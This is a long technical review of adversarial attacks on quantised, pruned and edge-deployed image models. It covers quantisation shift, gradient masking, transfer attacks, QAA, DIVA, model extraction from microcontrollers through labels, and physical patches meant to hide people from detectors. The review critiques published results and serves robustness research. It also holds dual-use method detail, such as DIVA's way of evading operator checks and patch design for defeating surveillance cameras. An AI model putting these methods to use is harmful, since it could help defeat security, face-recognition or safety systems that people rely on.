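In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) observed an effect called quantisation shift when they used full-precision networks to make PGD perturbations of increasing size. On two of their three tasks, the full-precision network's accuracy fell smoothly as the perturbations grew, while the accuracy of its 8-bit copy held up until they reached certain sizes, then dropped in jumps. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) cite a related finding by Lin, Gan and Han, whose quantised models resisted small perturbations better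 than the originals did, but large ones worse.

### What pruning removes

Pruning deletes weights instead of rounding them. Deleting the weights that contribute least to the output also reduces the attack's effect the least. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.80, −0.50, 0.04 and −0.03. An attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's sum by 1.37ε. If engineers prune the two small weights, the same perturbation still changes the sum by 1.30ε, or 95% as much.

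Networks can lose many weights without becoming less accurate. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) cites a study that kept only 15% of the weights in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with no loss of test accuracy.

Engineers often retrain a network after pruning it, which changes the remaining weights. Hao and colleagues pruned ImageNet models to a third of their size and then retrained them. The pruned models, some of which were also quantised, classified 17.1% to 33.5% of ordinary images differently from their originals, compared with 6.3% to 8.1% for models that were only quantised. An adversarial example made on the original is therefore more likely to fail on a pruned copy than on one that was only quantised, though Hao and colleagues didn't test transfer from original to compressed models.

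### Why gradient attacks can fail on a quantised model

Rounding leaves FGSM and PGD without a usable gradient. An attacker with score access can instead estimate a gradient by trying slightly higher and lower inputs, but rounding disrupts this as well. With steps of 0.05, inputs of 0.508 and 0.512 both give 0.50, so the estimated slope is zero. Inputs of 0.523 and 0.527 give 0.50 and 0.55, so the estimate is 0.05/0.004, or 12.5. Without rounding, both estimates would be 1. Researchers call it gradient masking when gradients become useless to an attacker.

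Costa and Pinto estimated gradients for three versions of a CIFAR-10 network. On average, 70.2% of the estimated values were zero for the full-precision version, 72.7% for the 16-bit version and 88.2% for the 8-bit version.

A related problem is gradient misalignment. Rounding changes the weights and the values between layers, so the quantised network's gradient may point in a different direction from the original's. Costa and Pinto measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the full-precision and quantised networks' gradients was 0.99 on one task and 0.00 on the other two, even at 16 bits.

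The zeros are hard to believe and may come from a fault in the measurement. On CIFAR-10, PGD images made on the full-precision network lowered its accuracy and that of the 16-bit network almost equally, which shouldn't happen if their gradients are unrelated. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found an average similarity of 0.118 between a ResNet-34 and 16 other models, many with quite different designs.

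Attackers can often get around zero gradients with a straight-through estimator, which rounds values as usual when running the network but treats rounding as having a slope of 1 during backpropagation. Costa and Pinto say this doesn't work with the number format in TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for microcontrollers. The alternative is to convert the quantised model back to full precision, attack that version, and hope the examples also work on the quantised one.

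### Attacking the quantised model directly

Costa and Pinto tested three small image networks on microcontroller boards. One classifies CIFAR-10 images, one detects whether a person is in view, and one identifies coffee plant diseases. They quantised each network to 16 bits and to 8 bits after training, which left accuracy on clean images within a percentage point of the original. All ten of their attacks were untargeted.

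They ran two score-access attacks and two label-only attacks directly on each version. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where lower adversarial accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Attack | Access | Adversarial accuracy, full precision | Adversarial accuracy, 8-bit | Average L2 change, full precision | Average L2 change, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 24.7% | 87.5% | 0.31 | 0.00 |
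| Square (L∞) | Scores | 6.1% | 82.3% | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Boundary | Label only | 7.7% | 6.5% | 0.19 | 1.38 |
| GeoDA | Label only | 11.0% | 13.0% | 0.77 | 2.08 |

ZOO estimates gradients from small changes in the scores. On the 8-bit network it could not estimate a useful gradient and left every image unaltered. The Square attack also relies on differences in the scores, because it adds random squares and keeps those that increase the classifier's error. The Boundary attack and GeoDA search for the border between classes and need only the class the network predicts. They fooled the 8-bit network about as often as they fooled the original.

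A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust. When Costa and Pinto ran the Square attack directly on the 8-bit network, its accuracy stayed at 82.3%. When they ran the attack on the full-precision network and tested the 8-bit network on the resulting images, its accuracy fell to 29.9%. The 8-bit network was vulnerable to adversarial images that the direct attack had failed to find.

Costa and Pinto conclude that quantisation moves images further from the border between classes, because the label-only attacks needed larger changes on the 8-bit network. That is plausible, but these attacks may not find the smallest change that works, so rounding could make the search less efficient without moving the border. The larger changes are still fairly small. The Boundary attack's average L2 change of 1.38 is less than the 1.74 possible within the usual L∞ bound of 8/255, although the attack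 changed some values by about 20 levels, and that bound allows only 8.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* describes a similar pattern. Its experiments used versions of an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network, each trained from scratch at a precision from 1 to 16 bits. The attacks included FGSM, a universal perturbation, the Boundary attack and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The last two still had high success rates on low-precision networks, but needed larger perturbations. The experiments simulated low precision in 32-bit arithmetic, so the results don't cover any effects of real hardware.

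### Transfer depends on how the attacker made the example

Costa and Pinto also made adversarial examples on the full-precision networks and gave them to the quantised copies. They conclude that the examples transfer poorly, but their CIFAR-10 results vary greatly between attacks:

| Attack on the full-precision network | Average L2 change | Adversarial accuracy, full precision | 16-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
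|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.08 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| Boundary | 0.19 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 0.77 | 11.0% | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| Square (L∞) | 0.65 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD, worked almost as well on the 8-bit copy as on the original. Results for the other two tasks were similar, with accuracy of 2.2% on the 8-bit person detector and 9.5% on the coffee network. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack also transferred well on all three tasks.

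How far an attack pushes an image past the border between classes explains these differences better than the size of the perturbation does. GeoDA changed the images far more than AutoAttack did, but its examples mostly failed on the quantised copies. DeepFool, the Boundary attack, GeoDA and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack all try to find the nearest point where the class changes, so their examples end up just past the border, where a slight shift in the model can make them fail. PGD and its variants keep increasing the loss within the bound, which usually takes the image further past the border. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack fits this explanation less well because it also minimises the change, but its examples had about three times the L2 size of those from their L2 attack.

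Part of the apparent protection probably comes from Costa and Pinto rounding the images before giving them to the quantised networks. DeepFool changed each value by about 0.001 on average, or a quarter of a brightness level. Most changes that small would disappear in an ordinary 8-bit image file, whatever model received it. Rounding doesn't explain all of the protection, though, because a 16-bit input can represent much finer changes, and the 16-bit copy still correctly classified 34.2% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

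Eslami Abyane and Hemmati found the same contrast on an HTC U11 Android phone. They made adversarial examples on a PC with FGSM, BIM (a repeated version of FGSM) and the Boundary attack, then saved them as image files and classified them on the phone. They tested MobileNetV2 and two larger networks in both TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, the phone version of the PyTorch machine-learning library.

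Moving the full-precision models from the PC to the phone usually changed the attacks' success rates very little. Quantising them to 8 bits lowered the median success rate by 3.6 points for FGSM, 2.4 for BIM and 23.8 for the Boundary attack. The largest fall was 37.5 points, for the Boundary attack on one network, and the smallest was 0.5 points, for BIM on another.

The Boundary attack should succeed every time on the model it was run against, because it only keeps images that the model misclassifies. But its success rate was low even on the full-precision models, which Eslami Abyane and Hemmati attribute to the 8-bit image format. An attack that often fails once its images are saved is a poor test of quantisation as a defence. They also didn't run any attacks directly on the quantised models, which an attacker who knew about the quantisation would probably do.

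### Transfer with a larger perturbation bound

Yang and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet. They used MI-FGSM with a perturbation bound of 16/255, twice the usual size. The table gives attack success rates.

| Surrogate | Target | 32-bit target | 8-bit target | 4-bit target | 2-bit target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | ResNet-18 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
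| ResNet-34, 32-bit | ResNet-34 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 79.6% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-34, 32-bit | ResNet-18 | 89.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-34, 2-bit | ResNet-18 | 91.9% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | ResNet-34 | 83.3% | 82.1% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | ResNet-34 | 80.8% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 89.2% |

When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, reducing the target to 8 bits lowered attack success by at most one percentage point. Using a surrogate with a different architecture lowered it by 10 to 17 points. So for the 8-bit models common on edge devices, knowing the architecture helped the attacker much more than knowing the precision.

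Below 8 bits, the drop in attack success may come largely from retraining. Examples made on the 2-bit ResNet-18 fooled the 5-bit version 99.2% of the time, but the 8-bit version only 92.1%. The 32-bit and 8-bit models therefore seem to form one group, and the models with 5 bits or fewer another. Rounding alone would probably produce a more gradual change. Yang and colleagues used a method for these models that involves training at low precision, so the two groups may simply have different weights.

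These results don't necessarily contradict Costa and Pinto's. The perturbations were much larger than those from DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, and MI-FGSM doesn't stop at the decision boundary. Tests on microcontroller boards also led Huckelberry and colleagues to dispute the claim that attacks transfer poorly.

### Quantization Aware Attack

Yang and colleagues noticed that a low-precision surrogate often helped attacks when the target had a different architecture. In the ResNet results, the 2-bit surrogate did better against most targets, though not against the 32-bit or 8-bit ResNet-34. They built on this with Quantization Aware Attack (QAA), which trains one surrogate to work at two precisions.

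Ideally, a surrogate with weights $w$ would minimise its classification loss at both 32 and 2 bits:

$$\min_w \sum_i \big[L(f_{32}(x_i,w),\,y_i) + L(f_2(x_i,w),\,y_i)\big].$$

This is difficult to train if the weights switch precision, because the running averages in the network's normalisation layers differ greatly between 32-bit and 2-bit weights. QAA therefore keeps the weights at 2 bits and changes only the precision of the values that pass between layers.

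The attacker starts with a trained 2-bit network and fine-tunes it for one pass through the training data. For example, odd-numbered batches could use full-precision values between layers and even-numbered batches could use 2-bit values. The attack then alternates in the same way over its 10 steps. A perturbation that works only at one precision becomes less effective on every other step, so the attack tends to produce perturbations that work at both.

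QAA changes only the surrogate, so an attacker can combine it with many existing attacks. These are success rates against 8-bit targets on ImageNet, with a ResNet-34 surrogate and a bound of 16/255. CIM is MI-FGSM with several kinds of random changes to the image.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 76.6% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| MI-FGSM with QAA | 91.1% | 89.7% | 93.2% |
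| CIM | 91.6% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| CIM with QAA | 97.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |

QAA helped MI-FGSM a great deal, but CIM with an ordinary surrogate did nearly as well as MI-FGSM with QAA. An attacker with a strong transfer attack therefore doesn't need a quantised surrogate to fool most 8-bit models at this bound. The full-precision ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about as vulnerable to MI-FGSM as their 8-bit versions, at 76.2% and 76.3%. But CIM's success rate was about 4 points lower on the 8-bit versions, and another attack, Admix, did nearly 30 points worse on them.

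QAA made more difference on CIFAR-10, where the bound was 8/255. It raised PGD's average success against 11 quantised networks from 56.0% to 79.0% with a small ResNet-20 as the surrogate, and from 42.5% to 81.4% with a ResNet-56. CIM did worse than plain PGD here, so a method that works well on large photographs may not suit the small images that many microcontrollers use.

Yang and colleagues give three explanations for QAA's success. First, its examples lose less of their effect to quantisation shift. On low-precision versions of ResNet-34, they disturbed the values passed between layers more than examples from a full-precision surrogate did. Second, QAA's gradients align better with those of other models, but the average similarity rose only from 0.118 to 0.125, which seems too small to account for the gains. Third, the surrogate's loss changes less sharply around its adversarial examples,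 so an example should still work if the target's loss has a slightly different shape. On ResNet-34, the paper's measure of sharpness was 71.8 for the full-precision network, 25.6 for the plain 2-bit network and 27.5 for QAA. Lower sharpness may explain why low precision helps, but not why QAA beats the plain 2-bit network.

### DIVA attacks only the compressed model

Hao and colleagues designed an attack, DIVA, that fools the compressed model while the original still gives the right answer, whereas most attackers want their examples to work on as many models as possible. Companies may have thousands of compressed versions of a model on different devices, and often use only the original for checks and debugging. An operator who checks a reported error by running the image through the original would find nothing wrong.

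For an image of class $y$, DIVA looks for a perturbation δ within the bound that maximises

$$p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x+\delta) - c\,p_{\text{compressed}}(y\mid x+\delta).$$

The aim is to keep the first probability high and lower the second. The weight $c$ sets how much fooling the compressed model counts, and is normally 1. DIVA finds δ with PGD, but follows the gradients of both models together.

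In one example, the two models classified a photograph as a pineapple with probabilities of 100% and 98.5%, so the objective started at 0.015. After the attack, the original model still gave "pineapple" 76.1%, while the 8-bit model gave "cairn", a pile of stones, 79.2%. That left at most 20.8% for "pineapple", so the objective rose to at least 0.55.

Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on quantised versions of ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121, with a bound of 8/255 and 20 steps. Each test used 3,000 ImageNet photographs that the models had classified correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the quantised model was wrong and the original was right. By this measure, DIVA succeeded 92.3% to 97% of the time, while PGD aimed at the quantised model succeeded 30.2% to 50.9% of the time.

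Having to avoid fooling the original model made DIVA only slightly less successful against the quantised models. It fooled them 95.1% to 97.0% of the time, compared with 98.4% to 98.7% for PGD. The figures also give a rough estimate of how often attacks on a quantised model transfer to its original. PGD fooled the quantised ResNet50 98.7% of the time, but did so without fooling the original only 40.8% of the time, so about 58% of its images must have fooled both models.

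DIVA normally needs the weights of both models, but an attacker is more likely to have only the one on the device. That attacker can extract its weights, scales and zero-points, and use distillation to train a full-precision surrogate for the missing original. Hao and colleagues did this with 12,811 images, and the attack succeeded 71.1% to 96.2% of the time. When the attacker had neither model and had to imitate both, the success rate fell to between 30.3% and 77.2%.

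Pruned models were no safer. DIVA succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on pruned models, whether or not they were also quantised. PGD's success rate was closer to DIVA's on pruned models than on models that were only quantised, probably because the pruned models differed more from their originals. When Hao and colleagues ignored the original model's answer, both attacks had a 100% success rate against models that were only pruned.

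They also attacked a face-recognition model that they had converted to 8-bit TensorFlow Lite for a device with a phone-type processor. TensorFlow Lite doesn't provide gradients, so they computed them on the training version of the model, which simulates the rounding. DIVA succeeded 98% of the time. In one case, the 8-bit model identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original still recognised Cage with 93.4% confidence. Hiding gradients on the device therefore gives little protection if the attacker has a close copy of the model that provides them.

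Making the model identify a particular wrong person was harder. A targeted version of DIVA could only narrow the result to about eight of the 150 people in the dataset on average, and an attacker who wants to unlock one person's phone would need more control. Operators can also make DIVA easier to detect by checking suspicious images on the compressed model that produced the error, although this takes more work when there are thousands of versions of the model.

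### What this implies for generators

None of these experiments used a GAN or another trained generator. Yang and colleagues mention GAN-based attacks as one type of transfer attack but don't test any. Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on full-precision models. We therefore have to infer from the methods themselves how well a generator's images would work against a compressed copy.

An AdvGAN image will probably still fool an 8-bit copy made by rounding the trained model, because rounding is unlikely to cancel the effect of many large, aligned pixel changes. The generator can change nearly every pixel by nearly the full bound, as it did in Xie and colleagues' tests. With a bound of 8/255, these changes have an L2 size of up to 1.74, about ten times the average for the AutoAttack images that transferred well to Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network.

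Adversarial images made on the larger model may not fool its compressed copy, mainly because AdvGAN's loss with κ = 0 allows images that only just cross the decision boundary. Such images may fail on the copy, as many of DeepFool's did. Transfer is also less certain if engineers pruned or retrained the model.

An attacker could also train the generator against the compressed model from the start. They could use a copy with simulated rounding as AdvGAN's target model and get gradients from a straight-through estimator, or switch the copy between precisions as QAA does. If they can only query the device, they could use dynamic distillation, which avoids the compressed model's zero gradients by taking gradients from a surrogate.

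DIVA's objective would fit into AdvGAN too. In place of the usual misclassification loss, the generator would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[c\,p_{\text{compressed}}(y\mid x+G(x)) - p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x+G(x))\big].$$

This might be harder for a generator than for DIVA, which uses 20 steps to find the narrow region where the two models disagree about a particular image. A generator would have to find it in one pass, for images it had never trained on.

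## What has been shown on real devices and through real cameras?

Researchers have fooled neural networks on real boards with FGSM and PGD, but not with a GAN. The physical evidence for GAN attacks comes from adversarial patches, visible patterns that someone can print and place in front of a camera. None of the GAN results below comes from an identified edge device.

### Copying a microcontroller's model through its labels

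Huckelberry and colleagues attacked two 8-bit networks from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for microcontrollers. One sorts CIFAR-10 images and the other decides whether a person is in view. Their attacker knows that the model uses 8-bit integers and has a supply of suitable images, but sees only the class the device picks. The attack has four steps:

1. Feed the device 50,000 images in place of its camera's and record the class it returns for each.
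2. Train a surrogate on those images and classes. Huckelberry and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 and MobileNet networks that already knew ImageNet.
3. Run FGSM or PGD on the surrogate with ε = 8/255, starting from 1,000 test images.
4. Feed the altered images to the device.

The surrogates picked the same class as the target for 82.7% to 83.8% of CIFAR-10 images. PGD then lowered the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and FGSM lowered it to 50.0%.

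Person detection lost much less accuracy. FGSM lowered it by 12.7 percentage points, from 86.1% to 73.4%, and PGD lowered it by only 10.4 points. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-class model is harder to fool because it has only one decision boundary and no nearby third class that an image could be mistaken for. The surrogates were also worse. They agreed with the target on 79% to 82% of images, though random guesses would agree on half, and their accuracy was about 70% to 72%, against 85.6% for the target.

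It's unclear how much the attacker gained from the 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10. The attacker sent images from the target's own training set, whose correct labels are public, and the target presumably classified most of them correctly. So the surrogate learned from nearly the same labels as any ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Huckelberry and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a surrogate trained on the public labels without queries. Queries should matter more for a product with private training data, but then the attacker would also have to find suitable images.

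Replacing PGD with a generator in step 3 would make this a GAN attack on a microcontroller, using static distillation with labels only. AdvGAN performed poorly with static distillation in Xiao and colleagues' targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. PGD performed far better here, but this test counted any wrong class as a success and used large pretrained networks as surrogates.

### What the boards themselves measured

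The half hour of querying on the fastest board matches the top speed of the boards' camera, 30 frames a second, at which 50,000 images take 28 minutes. The attacker's equipment imitates that camera, so it can't send images any faster. The slowest board processes about four CIFAR-10 images a second, which gives the 3.4 hours. Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 queries on each board and extrapolated the totals.

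The paper compares these times with the Square attack, whose faster version would take 67.8 hours on the slowest board. This amounts to about a million queries, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 images, so an attacker who wanted to alter fewer than 50 images would need fewer queries with the Square attack, provided the device revealed its scores. For person detection, the paper reports that the Square attack is 30.8 times slower, but this figure comes from dividing the Square attack's time on CIFAR-10 by the paper's own method's time on person detection. The two person-detection times, 43.9 and 2.2 hours, give a ratio of 20.

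Huckelberry and colleagues say they used one test rig both to copy the model from the hardware and to test the adversarial examples on it. But they chose the three boards to measure how long queries take, and they name a board only for those times, not for any accuracy figure. This probably matters little, since an 8-bit network should give nearly the same answers on any board that does the same integer arithmetic.

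### Is the attack specific to quantised hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues claim to exploit weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their own results on full-precision versions of the same networks don't support this.

| Task | Attack | Accuracy lost, 8-bit | Accuracy lost, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47.3 points | 44.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 35.3 points | 33.7 points |
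| Person detection | PGD | 10.4 points | 12.1 points |
| Person detection | FGSM | 12.7 points | 11.0 points |

With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 40% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so these differences could easily be due to chance. One of them runs in the opposite direction. Huckelberry and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the examples transfer equally well to both versions.

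The surrogate attack performs almost the same on the full-precision and quantised versions, but the performance of the rival attacks changes. The L∞ Square attack lowered the accuracy of the full-precision CIFAR-10 network by 82.2 points and that of the 8-bit network by only 5.2. The surrogate attack therefore looks strong on quantised models and weak on ordinary ones only by comparison. It is more accurate to say that it avoids the gradient masking that makes some direct attacks less effective.

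The comparison with those other attacks is also inexact. Huckelberry and colleagues copied the figures from Costa and Pinto, whose 8-bit CIFAR-10 network scored 87.5% on clean images, not 85.3%. Costa and Pinto's L∞ Square attack changed values by about 0.01, a third of the bound used here. The attack also did much better when they ran it on the full-precision original and transferred the images to the 8-bit network.

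Huckelberry and colleagues call their attack the only effective option against person detection on a device that returns only labels, because the Boundary attack and GeoDA had no effect in Costa and Pinto's tests. I would expect the Boundary attack to work there, since it only needs a starting image from the other class, such as any picture without a person. But in those tests it left the images unchanged, even on the full-precision network. A fault in the set-up seems a more likely explanation than a model that no label-only search can fool.

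### FGSM on a Raspberry Pi and an ESP32

Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing TinyML Security*, made FGSM examples on a PC and tested them on two cheap devices. A Raspberry Pi 3B+ ran a handwritten-digit classifier. An ESP32 microcontroller with 520 kilobytes of memory ran a model that recognises three hand gestures.

On the Raspberry Pi, the model misclassified 2.5% of digits at a perturbation bound of ε = 0.01, 24.5% at 0.1 and 67.9% at 0.31, which is close to the usual bound for MNIST. Larger bounds did not increase the error rate further. The gesture model misclassified 12.2% of inputs at 0.01, 31.4% at 0.1 and 95.8% at 0.9. Some of its errors at 0.01 were probably ordinary mistakes, since it also misclassifies 7.6% of unaltered gestures.

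Shah and colleagues describe the perturbations as invisible to the human eye. That can't be right for digits perturbed by 0.31, and it means little for gesture data. To attack the gesture model, someone would have to alter the sensor's signal or make the person move differently, and the experiment tested neither.

The headline rates, 67.9% and 95.8%, were the same on the PC and on the devices. Shah and colleagues conclude that the hardware makes little difference to a model's vulnerability. That fits the earlier Android tests, where moving a full-precision model to a phone usually changed little. However, they don't say whether they quantised the models. The digit classifier's file shrank to about a third of its size when they converted it for the Raspberry Pi, but discarding the data that a training program keeps alongside the weights could account for that. If the weights stayed at full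 precision, both machines did almost the same arithmetic, so their results should match.

The attacker's task was also easy. Shah and colleagues trained surrogates by querying the models, but they describe the FGSM attack as using the original model's gradients. The tests therefore show that white-box examples still work on a device, but they do not show how well examples made with a surrogate would work.

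### Using an edge model to attack a cloud model

An attacker can also use the model on a device to attack a larger model elsewhere. In *Sharpness-Aware Optimization for Real-World Adversarial Attacks for Diverse Compute Platforms*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider a company that puts one model on its customers' devices and keeps another in the cloud. The attacker has full access to the on-device model and uses it as a surrogate for the cloud model.

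Their attack modifies PGD. It looks for an altered image $x'$ that maximises

$$L(g(x'),y) - \lambda\,\|\nabla_{x'} L(g(x'),y)\|_2,$$

where $g$ is the edge model and $y$ the correct class. The subtracted term penalises images where a slight change would alter the loss sharply, on the theory that such images depend too much on the details of one model. To estimate how steep the loss is, the attack averages gradients from several copies of the image with random noise added.

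With ε = 8/255 and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the new attack transferred 14.0% to 51.5% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 5.9% to 31.8% for plain PGD. The most plausible cloud model tested was OFA-Large, with 450 million parameters. The new attack transferred to it about 14% to 15% of the time, so access to the edge model helped only modestly.

Ye and colleagues also let the attacker query the cloud model, which changed the success rate by at most 1.2 percentage points in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, they report their largest relative improvement, 22%, from a success rate of 15.14% to 18.47%. But their main results list 15.14% for an older method and 18.48% for the attack without queries, so queries did not improve the attack in that case.

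These experiments used no edge hardware and no GAN. The "edge" models were full-size versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-b/16, a vision transformer. Even at one byte per parameter, ResNet-50 would need about 25.6 megabytes, nearly 50 times the ESP32's memory. In several tests, the "cloud" model was smaller than the "edge" model. The results are best read as ordinary transfer tests between desktop networks.

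### From the scene to the model's input

All the attacks so far feed exact pixel or sensor values to the model. An attacker who can't break into the device has to change something in front of the camera. Huckelberry and colleagues imagine a sticker on a licence plate that hides the car from a parking monitor, or a printed pattern that hides its wearer from a security camera, but they test neither.

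Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) gave an early demonstration of the second idea in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They made a patch that could hide the person holding it from a person detector, and the patch also worked when they filmed it on camera. The patch, made without a GAN, looks like an odd, garish picture.

A patch has to survive several changes on its way to the model. The printer shifts its colours, the camera sees it from an angle and in uncertain light, and the software shrinks and often compresses the image. The usual preparation is called expectation over transformation. The attacker applies random versions of these changes to the patch $P$ during training and minimises the average loss:

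$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[L_{\text{det}}(T(P))\big].$$

Here $T$ is a random transformation, and $L_{\text{det}}$ measures how confidently the detector still finds a person. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) rotate the patch by up to 20 degrees, scale it to between 0.25 and 1.25 times its size, and vary the brightness by up to a tenth and the contrast by up to a fifth. Their loss multiplies the detector's confidence that there is an object by its confidence that the object is a person. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.72. Reducing the first to 0.2 lowers the loss to 0.16, and the detector is then likely to report nothing.

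They also penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera may not capture them. A smooth pattern should also survive compression better, since compression tends to damage the same fine detail.

Distance matters because the patch covers fewer pixels when it is farther from the camera. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the detector receives an image 416 pixels wide. A patch 20.5 centimetres wide would be about 25 pixels wide in the image at 3 metres, and about 16 at 4.5 metres. Many microcontroller models take much smaller images. In an image 96 pixels wide, the same patch would be only about 6 pixels wide at 3 metres, too few for any detailed pattern.

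Tests with posters attached to T-shirts are consistent with this. In *DePatch* (2024), every poster worked best at 3 metres and less well at 4.5 metres and outdoors. Clothes covered in an adversarial pattern held up better in those conditions, probably partly because more of the pattern was visible to the camera.

### Cropping and resizing inside the device

Software preprocessing can make an attack fail even after the camera has captured it. A face-recognition system first runs a face detector, crops the picture to the face and resizes it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these steps affect attacks, using 3,000 celebrity photographs, three gradient attacks and seven face detectors. The attacker knew the recognition model but did not always know which detector the system used.

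When the attacker correctly guessed which face detector was in use, at least 99% of the altered photographs avoided a match. In the worst cases, a wrong guess cut the success rate from 100% to 22%. The detectors draw different boxes around the same face, so the perturbation is shifted and rescaled when it reaches the recogniser. Three of the detectors draw similar boxes, and swapping one of them for another left the success rate at 98% or more.

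A perturbation can also change how the detector crops the face. With the same detector throughout, the boxes around the altered faces overlapped the original boxes by only 93% to 94%. This weakened LowKey, one of the three attacks, by raising the similarity between the original and altered faces from −0.58 to −0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The choice of resizing method made little difference, except in one momentum attack made with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. That attack barely worked even when the system resized images the same way, so the run may have gone wrong.

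Croft and colleagues reduced the problem by training each perturbation on several crops and resizing methods at once. Against the least favourable detector, LowKey's success rate rose from 66% to 90%. Training and testing used the same collection of detectors, though, so an unfamiliar one might still lower the success rate. The size of the perturbations is also unclear, because the stated bounds are 8 and 12 brightness levels, but the reported average PSNR of 12.5 decibels would mean typical changes of about 60.

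These were edited image files, with no camera and no GAN. A generator would have the same problem, because it learns where to put its changes from its training crops.

### Moths on a stop sign

Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, used a GAN to disguise a patch as an insect. A driver who notices a moth on a stop sign is unlikely to suspect an attack. Their generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a small picture, and training solves

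$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_v[\log D(v)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z,\theta}\big[\ell_f(A(G(z),x,\theta),t)\big].$$

The discriminator compares the generated pictures with real moth photographs $v$. The function $A$ pastes the moth onto the image $x$ at a position and rotation θ, and $\ell_f$ measures how far the target model is from predicting class $t$. Unlike AdvGAN's discriminator, which evaluates the whole altered image, this one evaluates only the moth, so the moth can be plainly visible as long as it looks like a moth.

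They tried two ways of choosing the position. The simpler one picks it at random, so that the moth is trained to work in many places. The other searches for a good position by sampling from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually moving the distribution towards the positions with the lowest loss. Backpropagation is little help in this search because a tiny shift leaves the pasted picture the same, so the gradient is almost zero.

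With 128-pixel moths, the search took about six minutes to produce 100 examples that made a classifier read a stop sign as an 80 speed limit, while random placement took about an hour. Neither method succeeded with 32-pixel moths.

Yakura and colleagues then set 50 attack tasks against Inception v3, each with one photograph and one target class. They counted a task as solved if training produced 100 adversarial examples within 50,000 iterations. This criterion is much more lenient than an attack success rate, because the generator can fail many times before it produces 100 successful examples. With the search, they solved 49 tasks using 128-pixel moths and five using 32-pixel moths.

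The moths that work well are also large. A 128-pixel moth covers 18% of an Inception v3 photograph and a quarter of the stop-sign image, where a driver would probably notice it. Each generator was also trained on a single photograph, so the attacker loses a generator's usual ability to handle new images without further training.

Moving the moths to random places weakened them, especially those made with the search. A small error in placing a sticker on a real sign might therefore stop the attack. Yakura and colleagues pasted the moths into image files and report no tests with printed moths or on a device.

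### GAN-made patches against person detectors

In 2021, Hu, Chen and colleagues made patches that hide people from a detector, using a GAN generator that could already produce realistic images and keeping its weights fixed. According to *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), their attack sends gradients back through the detector and then the generator to the noise $z$. It adjusts $z$ until the generator produces an image, such as a dog, that stops the detector from detecting the person wearing it. A limit τ on the size of $z$ restricts the search to inputs that produce realistic images.

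The limit forces a tradeoff between how natural the patch looks and how well it works. Guesmi and colleagues measured this on YOLOv3-tiny, a cut-down object detector, using mean average precision. They treated the detector's output on clean images as correct, so the score starts at 100% and a lower score means a better attack. The GAN-made patch lowered the score to 23.4% at τ = 1 and to 13.2% at τ = 100, but at τ = 100 it began to look unrealistic.

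Hu and colleagues' patches were designed mainly to look natural, but participants in a survey reported in *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) rated them natural only 14.0% of the time. Patches made with a diffusion model were rated natural 69.3% of the time, and those from Thys and colleagues 2.6%. The survey may have favored the diffusion patches, because the team that made them also ran the survey and first showed participants examples of what it meant by "naturalistic".

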